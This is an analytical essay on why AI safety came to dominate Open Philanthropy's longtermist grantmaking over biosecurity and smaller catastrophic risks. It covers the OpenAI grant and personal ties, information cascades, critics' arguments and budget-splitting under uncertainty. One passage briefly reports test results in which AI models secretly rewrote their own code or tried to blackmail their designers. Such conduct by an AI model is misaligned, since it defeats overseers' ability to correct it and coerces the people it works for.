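In an October 2025 appeal to new donors, Open Philanthropy said it could typically point them to AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal ones Good Ventures was funding. The claim gives a rough idea of how tight the constraints on staff were, because if they could spend Good Ventures' money wherever they liked, they would fund the better grants first and the gap would close. Some of the gap is due to things no adviser could change, since a conservative policy group may need conservative donors to be credible,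 and many grantees want only a minority of their income from one source. The claim may also be exaggerated, since it was meant to attract donors. But even a gap half that size would mean that the donors' preferences, and outsiders' perceptions of the donors, were keeping money from some of the AI work that staff rated most highly.

### The OpenAI grant and personal ties

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit. This was by far the largest AI grant Open Philanthropy had made, and it exceeded the roughly $22 million that the trend line gives for all its AI grants that year. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records $3.75 million over three years for MIRI and lists only Nick Beckstead as an investigator.

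OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other member, oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It said the case for the grant depended more on this access to OpenAI than on what the money would buy.

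Open Philanthropy disclosed at the end of the grant page that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI was one of the two leading companies of its kind, and had consulted them about the grant. It did not say which advisers these were, or whether anyone had stepped aside.

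Karnofsky had defended such arrangements in advance. He wrote in 2016 that if he asked his friends not to advise him or apply for money, he would lose some of the people whose opinions he valued most, and that under hits-based giving a few excellent projects might account for most of the good. His safeguards were to tell decision-makers about any relationship, look hard for opposing arguments and consult colleagues who had no such ties. These work best when an investigator has the conflict and a superior can correct for it. Karnofsky, who had the ties to OpenAI, was one of the two people who had to approve its grant, which left Tuna as the main check.

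In August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with grantees, and it later removed most of its earlier disclosures. It cited the privacy of staff and grantees, and it still records these relationships internally. The OpenAI disclosure is one of the few still public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the relationships it describes were typical.

Critics have asked whether the grant helped to build the technology that Open Philanthropy feared. *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* gives the view of someone on the funder's side who had reread the correspondence and spoken to Karnofsky. He saw practically no chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant. He thought that without it, OpenAI would more likely have raised money and set up its for-profit arm somewhat before 2019. He said that Karnofsky had used the seat to press the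 other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to prove what any one board member changes. Karnofsky himself said, in an interview quoted in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, that the seat let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at "a crucial early time".

Another participant in the board-seat discussion compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a breakthrough. On those numbers, $30 million buys 30 draws and a 26% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰). The grant would matter a lot if OpenAI had no other money. But its founders had pledged up to $1 billion, enough for 1,000 draws, and 30 more would make almost no difference. So the danger of the grant depends on how much of the pledge OpenAI could have drawn on.

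The OpenAI grant is probably the clearest case in which one person's connections could have changed AI's share. If the 80,000 Hours estimates for 2017 to 2019 include it, it accounts for $10 million of their $40 million a year for AI. Without it, AI's share of the two would have been 42% instead of 49%. The relationships may not have caused the grant, though. The argument from OpenAI's future importance looks strong in hindsight, and a funder with no friends there might have made the same grant.

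Karnofsky later married Daniela Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic with her brother and is its president. He has said that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Such interests could plausibly affect which AI grants a person favours, for example by making them less keen to fund groups that lobby against AI companies or expose their failures. It is harder to see why they would make a person prefer AI safety to biosecurity. Karnofsky had also left before the budget doubled in 2025 and before it passed $1 billion.

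### Whether other funders decided independently

Estimates of how concentrated AI safety funding is vary widely. By the estimates in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving supplied about 73% of what the listed funders gave in 2025. But in October 2025 Open Philanthropy estimated that climate philanthropy in 2023, at $9 billion to $15 billion, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, of which Open Philanthropy's $168 million would be 22% to 37%. The second estimate must include many donors whom the Bulletin leaves out, or much more governance work. Even so, Open Philanthropy described Good Ventures' giving, which it advises, as a concentrated share of the money, with blind spots that others could correct.

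Berger had called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk" in 2024. Habryka blamed Open Philanthropy for much of this reliance. He had worked for years on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a project meant to bring in more donors. He said Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged him and refused to pay Lightspeed's running costs. Another commenter found the refusal reasonable, since Jaan Tallinn could pay for those projects himself and independent donors should stay independent of Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time. He wrote that while the FTX Future Fund existed, more large donors had seemed to be on their way.

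The smaller funds decide differently from Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund appoints several recommenders for each round. Each estimates how much good successive amounts of money would do at each applicant, and software combines the estimates into a proposed set of grants, which the donors can adjust. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager usually investigated each application, the others scored it, and the fund paid for those with a high enough average score. Both methods pool several opinions, and Karnofsky thought pooling would screen out unusual projects. Yet both funds also gave most of their money to AI, so his method of letting a few people decide cannot explain that result.

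But pooling opinions helps only if the opinions are independent, and most of these people belong to the same few communities. Habryka helped to build the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process while Open Philanthropy was paying for his work on LessWrong. When recommenders with that background agree that AI matters most, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers would be.

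However, people in the same circle did not always agree on how to divide money. Beckstead investigated AI grants for Open Philanthropy in 2017 and helped to run the FTX Future Fund in 2022. Of the money that the Future Fund's staff chose to spend on AI and biosecurity, only 22% went to AI. Habryka thinks AI is the central problem but considers Open Philanthropy's overall portfolio "quite bad for the world". Shared social circles seem to have led people to rank AI among the top priorities, but not to agree on how much money it should get or who should receive it.

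### How much Berger's change of mind counts

Berger, who was won over from global health, is the best counterexample to the idea that AI's share depended on conviction alone, because it rose while he was in charge of the whole budget.

Berger's conversion still deserves somewhat less weight. He had worked beside Karnofsky since Open Philanthropy was a project inside GiveWell, and the colleagues whose forecasts impressed him had argued for AI all along. The people he relied on also helped choose who joined them. Muehlhauser, for example, told him that Lempel, who had investigated AI for Open Philanthropy in 2014, might be available to run the catastrophic-risk work. The board that made Berger sole chief executive included Tuna and Moskovitz, who had by then funded AI safety for eight years, so a sceptic might never have got the job.

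However, Berger changed his mind about how fast AI would improve, a forecast outsiders can check. He also did not adopt all of his colleagues' conclusions at once. In March 2025 he still called it an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster on AI, and said much would depend on finding enough good grants. The staff who had favoured AI for a decade could argue for spending faster, but they needed Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz to agree.

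## Did funders copy one another and hedge too little?

Copying among funders explains little of the rise in AI's share. Open Philanthropy, which gave most of the money, committed to AI before the other main longtermist funds existed, and those funds are too small to change the total much.

The charge that funders hedged too little is stronger than the charge that they copied one another. Open Philanthropy's policy of worldview diversification kept money going to global health and farm animals while AI funding grew, but it guaranteed nothing for biosecurity, nuclear risk or food supplies after a disaster. The two charges are also independent, since a funder that thinks for itself can still put nearly all its money into one cause.

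### How an information cascade works

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can come to copy one another. In their model people choose in turn, and each sees what the earlier ones chose but not what they knew. At some point the earlier choices outweigh a newcomer's private information, so the newcomer copies them. Economists call this an information cascade.

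Suppose AI and biosecurity start out equally likely to be the better cause. Each funder does its own research, which points to the right answer two times in three, and then announces its choice.

- The first funder's research favours AI, so it picks AI.
- The second funder's research also favours AI, so it picks AI too. (Had the research favoured biosecurity, the evidence would have been tied. Assume that a funder in a tie trusts its own work.)
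- The third funder's research favours biosecurity. But it can work out what the first two found, which makes the odds 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1 for AI. It picks AI.

The third funder would have picked AI whatever its own research showed, so its choice gives the fourth funder no new information. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every later funder. Even if a hundred funders agree, their agreement is no stronger evidence than the research of the first two, which gives an 80% probability that AI is the right choice.

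A cascade can also settle on the wrong cause. The first two funders are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. Otherwise they disagree, and the next pair starts afresh. So one cascade in five is mistaken:

(1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 20%

If eleven funders had instead shared their research and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only about 12% of the time. Adding more funders would lower that figure further, but it would not make the cascade more accurate.

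### Whether the funders' choices fit a cascade

A funder that copies others treats their gifts as a reason to give. In 2015, Elon Musk's $10 million gift instead made Open Philanthropy's staff hesitate, because it might pay for everything worth funding. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund's staff could see that Open Philanthropy had backed AI for years, and one of them had investigated AI grants there. They still put only 22% of their combined AI and biosecurity money into AI.

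Something closer to a cascade happened earlier, and it worked against AI. In 2012 Karnofsky took computer scientists' inaction as a sign that they had good reasons for it, and in 2014 Berger was still inclined to defer to them. Many of those scientists may have been drawing the same inference from their colleagues. Karnofsky stopped relying on that inference by asking people what they thought, which in the economists' model amounts to making private research public.

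It is harder to tell whether the smaller funds copied Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund both moved towards AI at roughly the same time as it did, which is consistent with copying, but all three may have been responding to ChatGPT, which came out in those years. Muehlhauser's remark that many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recent grantees already had a grant from his organisation, Open Philanthropy, is also ambiguous. The recommenders may have taken the earlier grant as a sign of quality, or the grant may have kept the grantee running long enough to apply.

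Records of what each evaluator thought before hearing from the others would be better evidence. If the Long-Term Future Fund's managers read the investigator's opinion before scoring an application, they scored it already knowing a colleague's view, so a high average meant less than it seemed to. The Survival and Flourishing Fund collects separate estimates, which at least leave room for disagreement.

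Shared advice is a newer way for funders to copy one another. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and during that year Coefficient Giving enlarged the team that works with outside donors from two people to ten. Donors who share an adviser can appear to have formed their opinions separately, so as outside money grows, a count of donors will overstate how many people have examined the case for AI. Open Philanthropy reduces the problem a little by fitting a separate portfolio to each donor's interests and welcoming independent advisers such as Longview Philanthropy.

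### The critics' case

Most critics argue that the people who make funding decisions share a background and a set of assumptions, and that others are penalized for disagreeing with them. These critics do not allege a cascade in the economists' sense, in which funders follow earlier funders' choices and disregard their own information.

The best-known academic version of this criticism is *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argued that scholars rank AI above climate change partly because there is less evidence about AI. Climate data rule out many extinction scenarios, but nobody can yet rule out a scenario about a machine that does not exist. They also complained that the field's main texts treat AI as a single hazard, although it covers many scenarios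 that each rest on their own guesses. They thought a ranking produced this way partly reflects the researchers' preferences and imagination.

They pointed out that Toby Ord, who ranked AI first among existential risks in *The Precipice*, had called it the most speculative major risk in the book. They also thought the outlook behind the ranking was rare, since fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey were consequentialists, and still fewer would accept the strong utilitarian view they saw in the field. But the outlook seemed to them to appeal to important funders, such as Karnofsky. In the book version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) added that the approach suits the interests of elites who contribute to existential risk.

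Their paper also reports that Open Philanthropy's grants up to December 2021 included $196 million for AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other global catastrophic risks. AI therefore received 66% of the money for AI and biosecurity combined, well above the 49% that 80,000 Hours estimated across all funders for 2017 to 2019. The two counts must differ in more than their dates, because the 80,000 Hours estimate implies about $123 million for biosecurity in those three years alone. That is more than Cremer and Kemp found for the whole period, though the 80,000 Hours estimate included other donors. AI may have pulled ahead of biosecurity at Open Philanthropy earlier than the estimates for the whole field suggest.

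One reply to Cremer and Kemp is that a new technology never comes with much data about its dangers, so a funder who waits for the data will act too late. There is also more evidence now. In 2025 Open Philanthropy could cite models that had secretly rewritten their own code or tried to blackmail their designers, although only in artificial tests. These results support the claim that AI systems can misbehave, but they do not show how likely extinction is, which is the number that Cremer and Kemp distrusted. Their argument is also a stronger objection to favouring AI over climate change than to favouring AI over biosecurity, because a pandemic engineered to end civilisation has no precedent either.

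Cremer and Kemp wanted the field to be more varied and citizens' assemblies to judge its recommendations. They relied on research by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a diverse group of problem-solvers can do better than a group of individually stronger ones. In his theory of hits-based giving, Karnofsky assumes nearly the opposite, that a broad group will reject the unusual projects that do the most good. They could both be right about different tasks. Many viewpoints seem likely to help in estimating how dangerous AI is, while one informed enthusiast may well be better at choosing a laboratory to fund.

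### Whether critics could speak freely

*Doing EA Better*, written in 2023 by about ten anonymous members of the movement, made a broader complaint. It argued that when people in effective altruism praise a candidate as "value-aligned", they usually mean that the candidate accepts a whole package of views, including longtermism, utilitarianism and the approach to risk that Cremer and Kemp attacked, and that organisations then hire and fund people who already hold these views. It called for more variety of discipline, politics and temperament, citing research on collective intelligence that links variety to better judgement.

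They offered two episodes as evidence that people suffered for dissenting. A pseudonymous entry to a contest for criticism of the movement had warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, and won nothing. They also alleged that several senior figures had tried to stop Cremer and Kemp's paper from being published, largely for fear of offending funders, and that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Much of the rest is the writers' own experience, which outsiders cannot check because the writers were anonymous. They said they withheld their names to protect their chances of future grants.

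If they are right about the fear, a funder learns little from a lack of objections, just as Karnofsky learned little from the computer scientists' silence in 2012. People whose salaries depend on one funder have an obvious reason to keep quiet.

A reader of the essay asked for one example of a high-quality deep critique that the movement had failed to consider properly. The request was reasonable, but it could not turn up critiques that people never wrote. The writers themselves reported that very prominent members of the movement had emailed them and seemed willing to discuss concrete changes. Open Philanthropy gave prizes to critics in its AI Worldviews Contest, also held in 2023, though its later grants show no sign that the critics persuaded it.

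In *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics*, an employee of the research organisation Forethought recalls wondering whether the movement's central ideas, particularly the belief that AI is a major existential risk, had spread because they were catchy rather than accurate. After getting to know the leaders, he was impressed by their decision-making. His testimony has some value because he started as an outsider with a blog, but he now works among the people he praises. Meeting thoughtful leaders also doesn't show how much of their confidence they took from one another.

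### How honest people can produce a biased consensus

Even without pressure or copying, a field can become biased through who works in it. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum have compared the movement to cryptocurrency start-ups, whose founders mostly expect prices to soar, because nobody else would start one.

In an invented example, ten analysts estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe as 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 10 and 14%, which averages 5%. The three most worried take jobs in AI safety and publish their views, while the other seven do other work. A donor who reads the published work sees an average of about 11%, more than twice the whole group's average, although nobody exaggerated.

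Biosecurity specialists, however, are also people who found the danger alarming, so selection inflates the risk estimates in both fields. It raises AI's share only if it is stronger in AI. That is possible because engineered pandemics have a natural counterpart that everyone accepts as real, while AI safety attracted people through an argument alone. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were selected for accuracy rather than concern, also rated extinction from AI as more likely than extinction from engineered pathogens.

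The 2021 essay that made the cryptocurrency comparison also looked for signs of motivated reasoning. Its main evidence was that outside reviewers kept lowering organisations' estimates of their own impact, mostly in animal welfare and among groups that promote giving. In longtermism, the writer found hardly any public analysis to cite except that of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people if harvests fail worldwide. An outside reviewer rated ALLFED's impact lower than ALLFED had, though still fairly high, and considered the group "uniquely transparent" rather than uniquely bad. So the clearest longtermist case of apparent bias came from a group that does not work on AI, and it was visible only because the group had published its estimates.

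A member of Open Philanthropy's staff replied that colleagues still ran many cost-effectiveness analyses internally. In AI, this person usually found a proposed project almost as likely to do harm as good, and so mostly funded research and training instead. This does not sound like someone straining to justify spending, but outsiders cannot check the account without published analyses. A year later, the essay's author conceded that it had examined the wrong people, because a small core group makes the most important decisions and the essay had barely discussed their work.

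Estimates also spread from one person to another. Karnofsky's 2021 forecast, for example, rested mainly on Cotra's framework, so a donor who treated the two as independent would have counted Cotra's estimate twice. Karnofsky said where his number came from, but people who repeat figures in conversation do not always do so.

### The EA Survey

In the EA Survey, Rethink Priorities asks people who identify with effective altruism how much priority different causes deserve. Up to 2020, global poverty remained the most popular single cause, though its support was slipping and AI's was growing. The wider community was therefore moving in the same direction as the longtermist funders, but was slower to put AI first.

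The survey is a weak check on the funders, partly because it asks people to rate causes rather than divide a budget. Someone who rates AI slightly above biosecurity might want to give AI 55% of the money or 90%. The funders also helped shape the respondents' opinions. Open Philanthropy paid for much of the career advice and many of the student groups through which people joined the movement, and more engaged respondents have tended to favour longtermist causes more strongly. Those respondents may have learned more about AI, absorbed the views of people around them, or stayed because they already agreed. A survey of people who had had no contact with the movement's organisations would be more informative, although few of them would have thought about the question.

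### What worldview diversification protects

Karnofsky set out worldview diversification in 2016. By a worldview he meant a set of moral and empirical assumptions that favours particular causes. One gives great weight to future generations, another to people alive today, and a third to animals. Open Philanthropy would put substantial money behind each worldview it found highly plausible, instead of estimating which was best and spending everything on it. This avoids the steeply falling returns of spending a very large sum on one cause, and it limits the loss if the favoured worldview is wrong.

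AI and biosecurity belong to the same worldview. It is coherent to care about the far future but doubt that AI is dangerous, yet the policy reserves no budget for that view. The split between AI and biosecurity depends on marginal returns. In Coefficient Giving's letter of March 2026, Berger says the organisation has traditionally tried to equalise the good done by the next dollar "within and sometimes across cause areas". He adds that some decisions between worldviews are still zero-sum.

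So a change in the staff's opinion of AI directly affects biosecurity's share, while global health has some protection. Equalising returns does spread out the grants, but it does so according to the funder's best guess and makes no allowance for that guess being wrong.

### Two ways to divide a budget under doubt

How much allowance a funder should make depends on how it treats its own uncertainty. Suppose it gives even odds to the view that progress on AI is worth nine times as much as equal progress on biosecurity and the view that the two are worth the same. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so the best way to split funding is in proportion to the weights it gives the two causes.

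A funder who maximises expected value averages the two views' weights before splitting the budget. AI's expected weight is (9 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5 and biosecurity's is 1, so AI gets 5/6 of the budget, or 83%. A funder who instead averages the best AI shares under each view, 90% and 50%, gives AI 70%.

With a budget of $200 million, the two methods differ by about $27 million. The table shows how much good each split loses compared with the best split under each view. The unit is the good done by doubling biosecurity's budget.

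| AI's share | Loss if AI is worth nine times as much | Loss if the two are equal | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 70% | 1.68 | 0.25 | 0.96 |

Maximising expected value gives the best average result by definition. It means accepting a bigger loss if the sceptical view is right, because a mistake matters more if AI is worth nine times as much.

The two methods differ because averaging the recommendations counts both views equally, whereas expected value counts the view on which more is at stake more heavily. It is not obvious which view that is, and much of the disagreement between the methods depends on what exactly the funder is unsure about. The calculation held biosecurity's weight at 1 and let AI's vary, which assumes all the doubt is about AI. Suppose instead that the funder is sure about AI but unsure whether biosecurity is worth a ninth as much or the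 same. Biosecurity's expected weight is then 5/9, and AI gets only 64%. If the two weights always sum to the same total, expected value gives AI exactly 70%, the same as averaging the recommendations.

An expected-value maximiser would defend 83%, and could fairly say that doubts about longtermist funding are mostly doubts about AI. People who distrust comparisons of stakes between views would defend 70%, and the reasoning behind worldview diversification supports them. Their case gets stronger as the claims about AI's value get larger. If the first view made AI worth 999 times as much, expected value would give AI 99.8% of the money, even though the funder saw a 50% chance that the causes were equal. Averaging the recommendations would give it 75%. Cremer and Kemp object that under expected value a large enough imagined outcome can outweigh any amount of doubt about it, a problem philosophers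 call fanaticism.

Coefficient Giving's split between AI and biosecurity in 2025 gives some idea of how bold it was. It committed $351 million to AI and $65 million to biosecurity. If returns are logarithmic, that split is right for a funder who values progress on AI about 5.4 times as highly as progress on biosecurity. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply a ratio of 3 to 1, which would have given biosecurity $104 million of the same total. If Ord was right and the two causes were otherwise alike, biosecurity was about $39 million short. The gap could also mean that biosecurity had fewer good projects, or that staff believed AI had become more dangerous since 2020.

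### What happened to the smaller causes

The clearest complaint about the harm done by this concentration came from the reader who doubted Jacco Rubens's finding that Open Philanthropy's funding for other catastrophic risks had held steady. This reader said that ALLFED had downsized massively, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (a small think tank) had shrunk, and the Future of Humanity Institute had closed.

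The reader gave no budgets or staff numbers, and an organisation can shrink for reasons unrelated to a funder's priorities. The Future of Humanity Institute is the weakest example. It closed in 2024 after years of friction with Oxford's philosophy faculty, and the reader acknowledged that funding was not the explicit cause. It had received more than $14 million from Open Philanthropy by late 2021, and AI was one of its main subjects.

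The other three cases are more plausible, because two funds that might have supported them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, had turned to AI. Less than 0.5% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round went to catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity, although its main donor, Jaan Tallinn, had co-founded the Cambridge centre.

In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, a donor outside the longtermist movement and long one of the largest private funders of nuclear security, announced that it would leave the field. Longtermist funders did not cause this, but it weakened Open Philanthropy's reason for staying out, which was that the field already had donors. By Open Philanthropy's own criteria, such a large departure made additional funding more valuable.

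These causes are cheap next to AI. One percent of Coefficient Giving's AI commitments in 2025 was about $3.5 million. Moving that sum to a field that spends $3.5 million a year would double the field. Under logarithmic returns the move does good unless progress on AI is worth more than about 69 times as much:

ln(2) ÷ ln(1/0.99) ≈ 69

This is the critics' best argument, and they can make it while accepting that AI comes first. It has two weaknesses. The logarithmic rule is least reliable in tiny fields, where the first few million dollars may buy very little. Coefficient Giving is also short of staff time. Muehlhauser expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year. If that is right, a grantmaker who spends several months learning about emergency food supplies to place $3.5 million gives up much more than that in AI grants. The funder could avoid the second problem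 by giving the money to an outside specialist to distribute.

### The hedges that funders did make

The largest funder's biosecurity grants have grown about as fast as its AI grants since 2024, so critics are wrong that AI is consuming its whole longtermist budget. But biosecurity is only a partial hedge against being wrong about AI, because part of the case for funding it is now that AI could make epidemics more likely. Open Philanthropy cited a survey of specialists and superforecasters who thought that an AI system matching top virologists at certain troubleshooting tasks would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by 2028. Within months, models had reached some of those abilities. If AI progress stalls, both the AI grants and some of the biosecurity grants lose value. Better ventilation and protective equipment would still help against a natural pandemic, and emergency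 food research would help in disasters unrelated to AI.

A single donor also needs to hedge less if other people are funding the alternatives. Open Philanthropy estimated that climate philanthropy was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy, and governments spend billions on pandemics, so all funders' spending together neglects AI. This argument is good for climate change and fair for biosecurity, but much weaker for subjects such as feeding people after a nuclear war, which have few donors of any kind.

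Within AI, Coefficient Giving hedges more deliberately. In March 2026 Berger said it had no single theory of how to make AI go well and was spreading its bets across work that seemed useful in many different futures. Its technical research, policy and training teams are organised by subject and allow for a range of AI timelines, while Claire Zabel's team plans for short ones. Coefficient Giving also expected that in 2026 some teams would expand existing grantees while others started organisations that could absorb much more money in 2027 and 2028. Starting organisations is useful only if there is still time to use them.

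These choices protect the funder if it is wrong about when AI will arrive or which kind of safety work will succeed, but not if AI turns out to be much less dangerous than its staff believe. In that case, grants planned for 2028 and grants planned for 2040 would both have achieved little. The organisation also has fewer of the people best placed to raise that possibility, since Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson, who produced its main estimates of AI's timing and danger, all left in 2025. Berger was glad that other institutions could now support such work, and Coefficient Giving pays for some of it. Outside researchers may find it easier to disagree with the funder than its employees did, as long as they don't depend on the funder for their next grant.
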